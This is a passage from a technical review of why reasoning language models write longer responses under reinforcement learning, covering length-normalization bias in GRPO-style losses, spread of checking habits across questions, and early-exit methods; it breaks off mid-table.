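The objective no longer explicitly divides by length, but *s<sub>i</sub>* is an average over tokens. Its gradient therefore contains 1/*L<sub>i</sub>*, and each token again has a weight of about *Â<sub>i</sub>*/*L<sub>i</sub>*.

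Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* that clipping makes the bias stronger in GSPO than in GRPO. In GSPO, when a response's probability ratio reaches the clipping limit, all its tokens drop out of the update together. Many developers also set a looser limit for increases in probability than for decreases. In their experiments, right answers dropped out when their ratio rose to 1.0025, and wrong ones when it fell to 0.998. More wrong answers than right ones therefore drop out, and the right ones dominate the update. Dividing by length favours short right answers, so responses shrink.

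They tested this on Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that takes images as well as text. When they changed only the loss, responses grew longer under GRPO and much shorter under GSPO.

The proposed remedy, LUSPO, multiplies each response's loss by its length, which cancels the hidden division. On test problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Base averaged 3,940 tokens per response after training with LUSPO and 2,611 after GSPO. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, a mixture-of-experts model, averaged 11,014 tokens with LUSPO and 6,757 with GSPO. Accuracy was also higher with LUSPO. The larger model solved 83.6 per cent of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 76.7 per cent with GSPO, and 76.3 per cent of the 2025 problems, compared with 59.2 per cent.

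Removing the division by length therefore made responses longer here, whereas it limited their growth in the Dr. GRPO runs. Both results fit the derivation, since dividing by length favors shorter right answers and longer wrong ones. Together they rule out the claim that length normalization always makes models write more.

Liu, Yin and colleagues report stable training with LUSPO on both models, so its most obvious drawback is the extra tokens. But LUSPO removes the division by length that offsets growth in a response's total weight, so in principle it shares Dr. GRPO's problem of updates that get larger as responses lengthen. Liu, Yin and colleagues treat faster growth in length as a sign of greater capability, which is the inference that Liu and colleagues had warned against. The accuracy gains in these runs give that inference some support, but a change in the loss can raise accuracy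 for reasons other than length.

### Training on only right or only wrong answers

If wrong answers drive the growth in length, leaving them out of training should stop it. In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) tried this with Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines three or four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. They argue that GRPO with a correctness reward amounts to repeated supervised training on the model's own responses, which makes right answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. They therefore compared GRPO with a simpler procedure that trains this way directly, using only right answers in one version and both right and wrong answers in another.

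Training on right answers alone kept response length roughly constant. When GRPO trained on both right and wrong answers, right answers got slightly longer. Wrong answers first got shorter and then much longer, even as their number fell. Samineni and colleagues attribute most of the growth in average length to wrong answers, and conclude that this growth comes from the design of the loss and is not evidence of better reasoning.

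The experiment supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. Training on wrong answers made the model's wrong answers longer, but it also raised accuracy on this task. GRPO reached 71.4 per cent, the simple procedure trained on both right and wrong answers reached 65.9 per cent, and the version trained only on right answers reached 53.6 per cent. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the same puzzle, though, the three methods finished within about two points of one another, so the loss in accuracy depends on the model.

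The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of dividing the loss by response length. Training against wrong answers lowers the probability of the steps that led to them, including answering too early, and this could lengthen responses under any normalization. A test of the bias has to leave out either correct or wrong answers, both with and without the division.

Mu and colleagues did this, though they measured length only indirectly. They used two models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. For each group they calculated advantages from all the responses, then discarded either the right or the wrong ones before the update. They tested the trained models with limits of 32,768 and 8,192 tokens per response. A model that relies on long responses should lose more accuracy under the lower limit.

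The table gives the loss for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, in percentage points, on the 2024 AIME and on the 2023 AMC, an easier competition.

| Trained on | Loss function | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers only | GRPO | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| Right answers only | GRPO | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Wrong answers only | Length bias removed | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| Right answers only | Length bias removed | 3.7 | 2.6 |

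Under GRPO, the model that learned only from wrong answers lost more accuracy, as expected from the length bias. But most of the gap remained after Mu and colleagues removed that bias; on the AIME, it narrowed only from 1.5 points to 1.2. Much of the tendency towards long responses therefore seems to come from learning from wrong answers, regardless of how the loss weights them. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the differences are small and accuracy under a limit is only a rough proxy for length.

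In the same experiments, training on wrong answers alone made the models less reliant on very long responses. Before training, the lower length limit reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME score by 16 points. After training, it reduced the score by 3.9 points. This is probably because Mu and colleagues stopped every response at 8,192 tokens during training and counted responses that reached the limit without an answer as wrong, so training discouraged them. Even a weak penalty on each token of a long failure can shorten responses when many failures are long.

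Leaving wrong answers out of training would be a poor fix in any case. The 7-billion-parameter model's AIME score fell from 55.3 to 49.2 per cent after it learned from right answers alone, but only to 54.9 per cent after it learned from wrong answers alone.

### How much of the growth the bias explains

Length still grew in several runs without the bias. It rose with the reward under Dr. GRPO, and throughout Nohara and colleagues' run with the DAPO set-up and fresh responses. Neither loss gives long wrong answers a weaker signal per token than short ones in the same group, so something else must have lengthened the responses, possibly useful reasoning. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, the bias accounts for the difference between the two length curves, which was largest late in training, when the reward was barely improving.

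Liu, Yin and colleagues argue that even under GRPO the bias has no large effect, because right and wrong answers contribute about equally to each update. Before clipping, their contributions are exactly equal in the sense that the advantages in a group add up to zero, and spreading an advantage over a response's tokens doesn't change its total. If one response in eight is right, it has an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong one has −0.38, so the seven wrong answers together weigh as much as the right one.

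If right and wrong answers always have equal total weight, the number of failures alone can't determine whether responses lengthen or shorten. The spread of lengths among right and wrong answers matters as well. This complicates the common prediction that responses should lengthen when most are wrong and shorten when most are right. Xiao, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Fast-Slow Thinking for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning*, reason that the preference for long wrong answers should prevail in the first case and the preference for short right answers in the second. Liu, Yin and colleagues describe the same tendency.

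The earlier example shows how if both right answers have 400 tokens and the wrong ones stay at 100 and 1,000. Suppose the model starts out equally likely to give any of the four, so the average length is 475 tokens. An update then shifts each answer's probability according to its weight.

| Response | Start | After a GRPO update | After a DAPO update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each right answer, 400 tokens | 25% | 27.0% | 26.1% |
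| Wrong answer, 100 tokens | 25% | 20.8% | 23.9% |
| Wrong answer, 1,000 tokens | 25% | 25.3% | 23.9% |
| Average length | 475 | 489 | 472 |

Under GRPO the long wrong answer becomes slightly more likely. Its own signal is negative, but the short wrong answer loses so much probability that some of it goes to the long one. Under DAPO both wrong answers become less likely by the same amount, and the average length falls. In the original example, where one right answer had only 100 tokens, the average would fall under both rules, though by less under GRPO. These figures come from a simplified calculation with an arbitrary step size. Real updates change parameters that all responses share, and clipping limits those updates. Still, the figures suggest that dividing by response length matters most when some failures are very short and others very long, which is more likely in base models such as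 the one Nohara and colleagues found unstable.

In experiments with easy and hard questions, response length changed in the predicted direction. Xiao and colleagues divided a set of geometry problems by how often Qwen2.5-VL solved them in eight attempts. Training with GRPO only on problems it solved at most a quarter of the time made responses much longer, with little gain in accuracy. Training only on problems it solved at least three-quarters of the time made responses shorter and improved accuracy. Similarly, Liu, Yin and colleagues found that under GSPO, responses got shorter when they trained on one set of questions about images and longer when they added harder mathematics problems.

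Hard problems may also need longer working, so both results fit the view that length is useful. Liu, Yin and colleagues explain the effect of the added problems this way, saying that they need more complex reasoning. The small gain in accuracy on the hard geometry problems counts against that explanation and in favour of the bias. Repeating the training without the length division would have separated the two explanations, but Xiao and colleagues didn't do this.

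Liu and colleagues also measured average text length when they compared R1-Zero with its base model, which gives a last, indirect check. The average rose from 621 to 4,965 for right answers and from 1,039 to 8,206 for wrong ones. Both became about eight times as long, so wrong answers stayed about 1.7 times as long as right ones. If the length division had caused most of the growth, wrong answers should have lengthened by a larger factor than right ones.

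The comparison may have hidden a widening gap, because R1-Zero solved most of the questions that the base model got wrong. Its right answers therefore include harder problems, which may have raised their average length. It is also unclear whether the training code divided by length, because DeepSeek-AI states its objective for R1-Zero without that division.

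## The view that habits from hard problems spread to easy ones

The length bias can't act directly on a question that the model answers correctly every time, because every response then has an advantage of zero. Responses to these questions still get longer. Wu and colleagues argue that this happens because the model uses the same parameters for every question, so when training makes it hesitate and check more on hard problems, it also does so on easy ones.

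### One set of weights for every question

In each step, GRPO adds up the updates from all the questions in the batch and applies the sum to the same parameters. Let ℓ<sub>e</sub> be the average response length on an easy question *e*, *g<sub>q</sub>* the update direction that comes from question *q*, and η the learning rate. For a small step,

$$
\Delta \ell_e \approx \eta\,\nabla_\theta \ell_e \cdot \sum_{q} g_q
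$$

If every rollout for an easy question *e* is correct, its gradient *g<sub>e</sub>* is zero, so only updates from other questions can change the length of responses to *e*. Those responses get longer if the updates point partly in the direction that lengthens them.

This is plausible for a habit such as checking. A model that has just reached an answer is in much the same position whether the problem was easy or hard, since it must choose between stopping and writing something like "Wait". Shared weights make it possible for habits to spread but don't guarantee it, because the model's input also includes the question, and the model can respond differently to different questions. Early in training for the 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs, Nohara and colleagues found that the average response length varied from question to question with a standard deviation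 of about half the overall mean.

A small change in such a habit can add a lot of text. Suppose that each time the model reaches an answer, it starts another 200-token check with probability *c*. The expected number of checks is *c*/(1−*c*), so the model adds an average of 200 tokens at *c* = 0.5, 600 at 0.75, and 1,800 at 0.9. Wu and colleagues describe the same effect qualitatively, writing that a word like "wait" tends to open a new stretch of reasoning and that these stretches accumulate.

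### The length-shift experiment

Wu and colleagues collected questions that the model answered correctly in every rollout at the start of training. They then trained it with GRPO and tracked the average length of its responses to those questions.

They left out the drift penalty, which still acts when all the rewards in a group are equal. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) shows this with 190 mathematics problems, each of which a small Qwen model had solved in either all of 512 attempts or none. When the model trained on these problems, the penalty caused nearly all of the change. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a model trained on problems it could not solve earned no reward, and the penalty made its shortest responses far shorter.

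Without the penalty, the questions in Wu and colleagues' set gave no training signal as long as the model kept getting them right, but the average response length on them still rose. It also rose when Wu and colleagues gave the same base model supervised training instead. Both increases appeared on test questions as well as training questions. Wu and colleagues call this "length shift".

The test questions are stronger evidence than the training questions. A training question that gives no signal at first can give one later if the model answers it incorrectly. If one rollout in 32 is wrong, for example, it gets an advantage of about −5.6 and each of the others gets +0.18. Test questions are never used in updates, so training on other questions must have caused the longer responses.

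The supervised result shows that responses to solved questions can lengthen without GRPO's loss. But a model that imitates long responses will probably write longer ones on all questions, so the result doesn't show that the habit came from hard problems in particular.

To find out what had changed in the responses, Wu and colleagues counted how often about 50 "reasoning words", including "wait", "however" and "verify", appeared in them. They compared test questions that the model always answered correctly with questions it got right less than 60 per cent of the time. As responses lengthened, the count rose on both sets, but more on the hard one. Wu and colleagues conclude that these words help the model explore when it is uncertain, and that training on hard problems makes them more likely on all problems.

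The count is weak support for that conclusion because the list also contains "then", "so", "let", "next" and "therefore", which appear in almost any mathematical working. A model that only wrote more algebra would use more of these words. Counting the words per thousand tokens would show whether hesitation had become more common, but Wu and colleagues report the count rising with length, which would happen either way.

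Some of the added text may also have been useful. A model that answers correctly 32 times out of 32 could still have a true failure rate of up to about 9 per cent, so extra checking might prevent an occasional error.

Training also doesn't always make responses longer. In a later experiment, Wu and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-distilled model with a cap of 8,192 tokens per response and without Dynamic Outlier Truncation, the remedy they propose. Its average response fell from 15,498 tokens to 6,879 on the 2024 AIME, and from 10,316 to 4,851 on AMC problems. As in the runs by Mu and colleagues, the cap probably discouraged very long attempts. If habits spread from hard problems to easy ones, the habit of finishing within the cap should spread too.

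### Other evidence that habits spread

A habit of brevity can spread from one hard problem to many others. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* reports an experiment in which a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model was trained on a single hard geometry problem. One rewarded response gave only the correct number, with no working. Over 58 training steps, average response length fell from 510.7 tokens to 45.7, mostly in the first 20 steps. Accuracy on other problems then fell, from 65.0 to 48.4 per cent on MATH-500 and from 39.8 to 25.3 per cent on the AMC. Training on a single problem is an extreme case, though, and in an ordinary batch the effects of different problems partly cancel.

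Wu and colleagues' remedy gives some evidence from more typical training that habits spread, though in this case from easy questions to hard ones. The remedy alters fewer than 0.5 per cent of responses, all of them to questions that the model got right in every rollout. Adding it reduced average response length on the AIME, a set of hard problems, from 6,879 tokens to 5,151.

The geometry experiment was part of a larger comparison in which the same model was trained separately on easy, medium and hard problems. Training on easy problems shortened responses, as it did in the geometry runs by Xiao and colleagues. To see what else had changed, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. Training on medium problems strengthened features linked to verification and to drawing conclusions. Training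 on hard problems, which the model had failed in all eight attempts before training, often weakened reasoning features and strengthened ones linked to filler and connecting phrases.

This suggests revising Wu and colleagues' account. Their hard set includes every question with a success rate below 60 per cent, many of which would count as medium in the other study. The model may learn useful checking mostly from problems it sometimes solves, while the hardest problems may make it wordier without adding much reasoning. Either effect could make responses to easy questions longer.

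*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports that models gradually forget how to solve easy MATH-500 problems while learning hard ones. In *POPE* (2026), adding easy problems to a hard training set sped up early progress on the hard ones, but performance then levelled off below what training on hard problems alone achieved. Skill at one kind of problem evidently doesn't carry over to another just because the weights are shared. A general habit like checking may carry over more easily, since it depends less on the content of the problem, but neither experiment measured response length.

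In the Countdown runs by Samineni and colleagues, right answers barely lengthened under GRPO, which counts against this view. If a checking habit had spread to puzzles the model could already solve, right answers should have become longer. But the puzzles were all of one kind, so they may have varied too little in difficulty for a habit to spread from hard ones to easy ones.

### Why wrong answers run long

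Liu and colleagues attribute long wrong answers to the weak penalty GRPO puts on each token in them. *Re²* instead argues that after a bad start, the model keeps extending and patching the flawed attempt when it would do better to start over, so failures use more tokens than successes.

To test how much the start matters, the researchers took wrong responses from two models and cut them off after 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of their length. They had the model continue from each point and compared its accuracy with what it achieved from scratch. The more of the wrong response the model was given, the less often it reached the right answer. For most wrong responses, accuracy was already markedly lower when the model continued from the first 20 per cent.

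This shows that a bad start is hard to recover from. The evidence that it also makes responses longer comes mainly from reading examples, and one of them doesn't quite fit because the long response started correctly. In this AIME problem, the task is to find the real values of *k* for which a line touches a circle at exactly one point. The short response derived the equation of the line, 8*x* − 6*y* = 8*k* + 7, set the distance from the circle's centre equal to the radius, and got the correct answer of 77. The long response reached the same equation, but then misread the coordinates of two points while deriving it again and continued with the wrong equation.

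*Re²* provides a better test by training the model to abandon an attempt and start over when that is more likely to succeed. Under ordinary training with DAPO, wrong answers were noticeably longer than right ones. When the model could restart, right answers, wrong answers and abandoned attempts were similar in length. The method's objective still divides by response length, so the bias was still present, which suggests that the bias alone doesn't create the gap. However, a restart also ends the response, so some attempts that would have become long wrong answers no longer count as wrong.

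The two explanations are compatible. Patching would make wrong answers longer even in a model that has never had reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek-V3-Base's wrong answers were already much longer than its right ones. The loss bias would then make it harder for training to remove this tendency, so the gap in length should persist or widen.

### Separating the explanations

Wu and colleagues' experiment doesn't show whether the habit that spread was useful on the hard questions or a side effect of the loss. Their objective averages over each response's tokens, as the original GRPO does, so the length bias affected training on the hard questions. It could have made long responses to those questions more likely even if the extra reasoning didn't help, and shared weights could then have produced the same rise in length on the easy questions. The spread of habits explains how longer reasoning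 reaches questions that don't need it, but not why reasoning grows longer on the hard ones in the first place.

A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same questions with the same length cap. One would use GRPO's division by length and the other a constant divisor, as in Dr. GRPO. At intervals, both copies would answer a fixed set of test questions that the starting model always got right. The explanations predict different results:

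| Cause of growth on hard questions | Length on solved questions, dividing by length | Length on solved questions, constant divisor |
|---|---|---|
| Loss bias only | Rises | Stays about the same |
| Useful reasoning only | Rises | Rises about as much |
| Both | Rises | Rises less |

A third copy, trained only on problems that the model usually solves, would show whether responses grow longer even without hard problems. The learning rates would also need adjusting, since a copy that learns more slowly might lengthen its responses more slowly for that reason alone.

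No published study appears to have run this test. Nohara and colleagues came close when they compared GRPO's and DAPO's losses, but they didn't track questions the model could already solve.

Wu and colleagues also tried a version of their method that doesn't divide by each response's own length. The resulting model wrote longer responses, averaging 6,334 tokens on the AIME, compared with 5,151 with the division, and 3,964 on AMC problems, compared with 3,140. They attribute this to the changed loss, which gives long responses more total weight. In that set-up, dividing by length was evidently not what kept responses long. But both versions also cut off unusually long responses to questions the model always solved, which suppresses the effect in dispute. And removing the division can lengthen responses, as it did with LUSPO, even if dividing by length had earlier helped to make them long.

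## Whether re-checking changes the answer

Much of a long response comes after the model first reaches an answer, as it re-checks its work. Re-checking improves accuracy only if it corrects more wrong answers than it introduces. Researchers can measure this by comparing the model's answers before and after re-checking.

### Locating the first answer

A reasoning trace doesn't mark where one attempt ends and the next begins, so researchers have to find the boundaries. *The First Impression Problem* (2025) cuts the trace at paragraph breaks or at words such as "Wait" and "But", then takes the earliest piece that contains the final answer. This can pick the wrong piece if the same number appears earlier for some other reason.

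*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) numbered the lines of each trace and had a language model list every line that gives a candidate answer, without judging whether it is right. A program then compared each candidate with the reference answer. People who checked 426 of these extractions accepted 94 per cent. Two language models, each given two sets of instructions, placed the first answer at similar points in the trace.

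### The 2 + 3 study

*Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of overthinking in reasoning models. Chen, Xu and colleagues asked several models to add 2 and 3. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba, reached the answer after 39 tokens. It then solved the problem twelve more times, with methods such as counting objects, subtracting, and using binary and Roman numerals, and finished at 901 tokens.

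Chen and colleagues then ran QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 on three sets of mathematics problems: 2,305 elementary-school problems (ASDIV), 1,319 somewhat harder ones (GSM8K), and MATH-500. They used another language model to split each response into solutions, stretches of text that each state an answer. Most responses contained two to four solutions. In more than 92 per cent of the responses that contained a right answer, the first solution was already right. On ASDIV, QwQ's first solution averaged 287 tokens, or 38.7 per cent of the response.

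To put a number on the waste, they defined outcome efficiency:

$$
\text{outcome efficiency}=\frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_1\frac{\hat{T}_1}{T_1}+\sigma_2\frac{\hat{T}_2}{T_2}+\dots+\sigma_N\frac{\hat{T}_N}{T_N}\right)
$$

Here *N* is the number of questions, *T<sub>i</sub>* is the length of response *i* in tokens, and *T̂<sub>i</sub>* is the number of tokens up to the first right answer. The factor σ<sub>i</sub> is 1 if any solution in the response is right and 0 otherwise. The response to 2 + 3 scores 39/901, or 4.3 per cent. Suppose a second response first reaches the right answer at token 600 of 1,000, and a third never does. The second scores 60 per cent and the third scores 0, so the average over the three questions is about 21 per cent. On actual test sets, QwQ scored 41.9 per cent on ASDIV and 52.3 per cent on MATH-500, and R1 scored 45.9 per cent and 51.0 per cent.

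The measure is only useful for comparing models of similar accuracy. A model that writes one solution and stops gets a score equal to its accuracy, so Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which solved 75.4 per cent of MATH-500, scores higher than QwQ, which solved 93.0 per cent. The measure also credits a right answer that the model later abandoned, because σ<sub>i</sub> counts any right solution in the response.

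Chen and colleagues also had GPT-4o group the solutions by method. QwQ's thirteen solutions to 2 + 3 used seven methods, and the first solutions to use each method together made up 35.8 per cent of the tokens. Across the three test sets, the second solution often repeated the first one's method, while the third more often tried a new one. Repeating a method is probably the weaker check, since the model may make the same mistake twice.

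### Confirming and correcting

Kang and colleagues gave eight reasoning models, the largest with 685 billion parameters, five sets of mathematics problems and collected 3,427 responses from each model. Within each response, they compared each candidate answer with the one before it. They call a reflection confirmatory if it leaves the answer unchanged, whether right or wrong, and corrective if it changes a wrong answer to a right one. More than 90 per cent of reflections were confirmatory, and in most cases less than 2 per cent were corrective.

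Those shares make re-checking look worse than it is, because many of the answers were already right. A fairer measure is how often a wrong answer is followed by a right one, which happened only 3.6 to 5.9 per cent of the time in two small models that Kang and colleagues trained on reasoning traces. Depending on the model, the text after the first answer took up 16.8 to 47.8 per cent of all tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

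They also compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 7.7 points from better first answers and 0.1 from later reflection. The 32-billion-parameter model gained 4.6 points from the first and 0.3 from the second. If DeepSeek-AI are right that added reasoning is useful computation, most of the benefit in these models must have come before the first answer. GRPO would still reinforce the re-checking that came after the first answer whenever the response was correct.

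Re-checking may have a different use as training material. Kang and colleagues took reasoning traces that stated the right answer more than six times and made six versions of them, cut off at each of the first six candidate answers. They then trained two small models on each version, using the same total number of tokens. Models trained on the six-candidate version were on average 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on the one-candidate version, although it covered only half as many questions. Nearly all of that gain, 3.75 points, came from more accurate first answers, and the models became hardly any better at correcting themselves. Kang and colleagues suggest that traces with more reflection show a model several ways to solve the same problem.

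### Signals that an answer is right

A model might keep checking because its internal activity doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested this on six reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025). They split each trace where a phrase such as "wait" or "double-check" began a new attempt, and recorded the model's internal activity at the end of each attempt. They then trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from that activity whether the answer just reached was correct.

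For an 8-billion-parameter model on MATH, the probe gave a right answer a higher score than a wrong one 84 per cent of the time. Its confidence differed from the actual share of right answers by about 3 points on average. But the probes did not transfer well to other kinds of problem. A probe trained on GSM8K did little better than chance on logic puzzles, at 56 per cent. The confidence of one trained on MATH was off by an average of 28 points on AIME problems.

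Zhang and colleagues then used the probe to decide when to stop the same model on MATH. Stopping once the probe's confidence passed 0.9 saved 19 per cent of tokens and left accuracy at 88.6 per cent. A threshold of 0.85 saved 24 per cent of tokens and left accuracy at 88.2 per cent. The model had kept writing after its internal activity held enough information to stop. It may not have been able to act on that information, since a probe can find patterns that the rest of the network doesn't use.

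Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025, *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*) used R1's recipe to train a model on the Countdown number puzzle. They could disable its self-verification by acting on as few as three attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. This suggests that, at least on this puzzle, the written check depends on a real comparison inside the model.

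### SAGE

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, argue that reasoning models can already recognise when to stop, but that the usual way of sampling text hides this. They began by locating the first line with the right answer in responses to MATH-500. In each of the three models they tested, more than half of the correct responses continued past that line. A response counts even if it continues for only one more line, so this share doesn't measure how much text was redundant. In one example, the model reached the answer in 500 tokens and wrote 452 more.

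Ordinary sampling never compares alternative lines of reasoning. Huang and colleagues built a search that keeps *m* partial traces side by side. At each step it extends every trace with each of its 2*m* most probable next tokens, and keeps the *m* extended traces with the highest average log probability:

$$
\Phi(y_{\le k})=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid y_{<i},x)
$$

Here *x* is the question and *y<sub>1</sub>* to *y<sub>k</sub>* are the tokens written so far. When the end-of-reasoning marker is among a trace's likely next tokens, the search accepts that trace and the model writes its answer.

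Huang and colleagues tested the search on 100 MATH-500 problems with the 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. Ordinary sampling solved 84 per cent with an average of 3,419 tokens, while the search with four traces solved 92 per cent with 2,609. Scoring each trace only by its newest token shortened responses further, to 2,129 tokens, but accuracy fell to 79 per cent. With the average score, when the end marker appeared among the candidate tokens, it ranked first, at least in the wider searches. They take this as a sign that the model is confident it has finished.

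The results don't fully support that interpretation. The search returns the first trace to finish, which favours short traces whether or not the model can tell that it is done. The gain in accuracy shows that short, correct traces exist and that average probability helps find them. It doesn't show that a model writing a single trace has the same information, since that model has no other traces to compare.

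The search is slow because it works token by token, so Huang and colleagues made a version called SAGE that extends each trace by a whole reasoning step at a time. In reinforcement learning, they use SAGE to generate two of the eight responses to each question and ordinary sampling to generate the other six, without changing the reward or the loss. SAGE's responses are shorter and more often right, so they tend to earn higher advantages, and training makes their style more common. At test time the model writes a single response with ordinary sampling.

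The table gives accuracy and average response length before training, after plain GRPO and after GRPO with SAGE. DeepSeek trained the first two models on R1's outputs.

| Model and test | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 83.2%, 4,882 tokens | 83.6%, 3,907 | 84.8%, 2,915 |
| 1.5B, AIME 2025 | 20.9%, 11,669 | 24.1%, 8,263 | 26.5%, 7,479 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 91.6%, 3,871 | 92.0%, 3,219 | 93.0%, 2,141 |
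| 7B, AIME 2025 | 37.1%, 12,540 | 38.4%, 10,123 | 38.0%, 6,583 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 94.4%, 5,640 | 93.6%, 4,470 | 95.0%, 3,015 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 67.3%, 18,342 | 66.6%, 13,981 | 66.6%, 10,052 |

SAGE shortened responses in every comparison, usually by far more than plain GRPO did. Accuracy held steady or improved, except for small losses on AIME 2025. That test has only 30 problems, so chance could explain those losses and most of the gains on it. After training, the models more often stopped soon after their first right answer. SAGE took modestly longer to train, at 30.2 hours for the smallest model compared with 27.1 for plain GRPO.

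Responses got shorter under both methods, even though both used GRPO's division by length, which Liu and colleagues hold partly responsible for growth in response length. These models began with very long responses, like the distilled model whose responses Wu and colleagues saw shorten. Applying the same loss to two shorter, more accurate responses per question was enough to shorten the models' responses much further.

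### Right answers that the model abandons

Re-checking can also do harm. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026), a study from Meta, examined the effects of quantization, which compresses a model by storing its numbers with fewer bits. Compressing the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-distilled model from 16 bits per weight to 3 with the AWQ method reduced its accuracy on MATH-500 from 85.6 to 47.0 per cent and lengthened its average trace from 5,200 tokens to 23,400.

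The researchers had GPT-5 sort the wrong responses by cause, after tuning its prompt until it agreed with human labels more than 95 per cent of the time. They counted an error as overthinking if the response reached the right solution at some point but did not give it as the final answer.

| Version of the model | Errors on 500 problems | Right answer reached, then lost |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 72 | 19 (26%) |
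| 3-bit AWQ | 265 | 139 (52%) |

The figure of 52 per cent is the worst case in the study. Another 3-bit method produced only 39 such errors, and compression harmed larger models much less. The uncompressed model's 19 errors matter more for ordinary use. They make up 3.8 per cent of all the problems, about as large as the gains Kang and colleagues measured from reflection in other models. In some of these cases the model may have guessed the correct answer from several candidates, and so had little reason to keep it.

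To find out why compression has this effect, the researchers had both versions continue the same text and compared their predictions for the next token. The predictions differed most on words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", and least on mathematical symbols. They also differed most where the uncompressed model was least certain what to write next, and hesitation words are more often among the likely choices at those points. A small error in the weights can therefore start another round of re-checking.

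They tested this by lowering the scores of 50 hesitation words every time the model chose a token. Under 3-bit AWQ, the number of lost right answers fell from 139 to 58, and total errors fell from 265 to 194. Other errors must have risen by 10, so suppressing doubt also did some harm. The penalty also shortened the uncompressed models' traces by 5.6 to 10.0 per cent on average and slightly raised their accuracy. But the researchers reported the best of several penalty strengths for each model, so the results may look better than they would have with a strength fixed in advance.

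### Stopping a trace from outside

Developers can train a model to write fewer redundant checks, or leave it unchanged and use a second program to stop it, an approach called early exit. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026) found that five reasoning models wrote 41 to 52 per cent of their reasoning tokens after first reaching their final answer. The program has to detect when the model has reached its final answer without knowing whether that answer is right.

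A model that is interrupted at intervals and asked for an answer may give the same guess twice when it has barely started on the problem. Stopping it as soon as two successive answers agree therefore fails badly. PUMA, a program by Min and colleagues, instead waits for evidence both that the reasoning has begun to repeat itself and that the answer is stable.

1. A small language model turns each reasoning step into a list of numbers that represents its content. The researchers trained it to place steps that repeat earlier reasoning close together.
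2. If a step is similar enough to the one before it, the program marks that point as a possible place to stop.
3. At the marked point, it asks the model for a trial answer and calculates a confidence from the probabilities of the answer's tokens.
4. It lets the model continue to the next marked point and asks again.

With *A* for the trial answers and *C* for the confidences at the two marked points, the program stops the model if

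$$
C_1>0.98,\qquad A_2=A_1,\qquad C_2\ge C_1-0.03
$$

Suppose the model gives 77 with confidence 0.99 at the first point and 77 with confidence 0.97 at the second. The answers agree and the confidence has dropped by only 0.02, so the program stops the model. If the second answer had been 75, the model would have kept reasoning. A fallback rule ends very long traces that repeat themselves without passing these tests.

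The table compares PUMA with three methods that use only the trial answer. The model is again DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, and accuracy is averaged over five mathematics and science test sets.

| Method | When it stops | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | The model ends by itself | 58.0% | none |
| Answer Convergence | Successive trial answers agree | 35.1% | 81.9% |
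| Dynasor | Trial answers agree and seem certain | 45.9% | 36.6% |
| DEER | A trial answer is confident enough | 57.9% | 21.5% |
| PUMA | Reasoning repeats and the answer is stable | 60.2% | 35.6% |

PUMA saved 26.2 per cent of tokens on average across five models. Its apparent gain in accuracy is fragile, because it beat full reasoning on two test sets that have only 30 problems each but count as much in the average as the larger ones. On OlympiadBench, a larger set of competition problems, it scored 55.6 per cent against 57.6 for full reasoning, and 72.3 against 75.0 with a stronger Qwen model, so some of the text it removed was evidently useful.

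In *The Evolution of Thought*, Wei, Pang and colleagues (2026) track how highly the marker that ends the reasoning ranks among the possible next tokens, and stop the model when the pattern in its rank suggests that more reasoning won't help. They report saving up to 44 per cent of tokens without losing accuracy.

### What an occasional correction is worth

A check that rarely changes an answer can still be worth doing. Kang and colleagues found that stopping Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer saved an average of 4,524 tokens per question but lowered accuracy by 3.8 points. Full reasoning therefore used about 119,000 extra tokens for each error it prevented, or about $1.20 at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens. That is poor value for a homework question, but worth paying if a wrong answer would put a faulty program into use.

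A small fall in accuracy can also mean a large rise in errors. On MATH-500, stopping early lowered accuracy from 97.4 to 94.4 per cent, which more than doubled the error rate from 2.6 to 5.6 per cent. Part of that loss may come from the program that detected the answers, because it could stop the model at a line that only looked like an answer.

Studies that count only correct final answers can't weigh these costs and benefits properly. Suppose a model answers 100 questions as follows.

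| First answer | Final answer | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 80 |
| Wrong | Right | 3 |
| Right | Wrong | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 15 |

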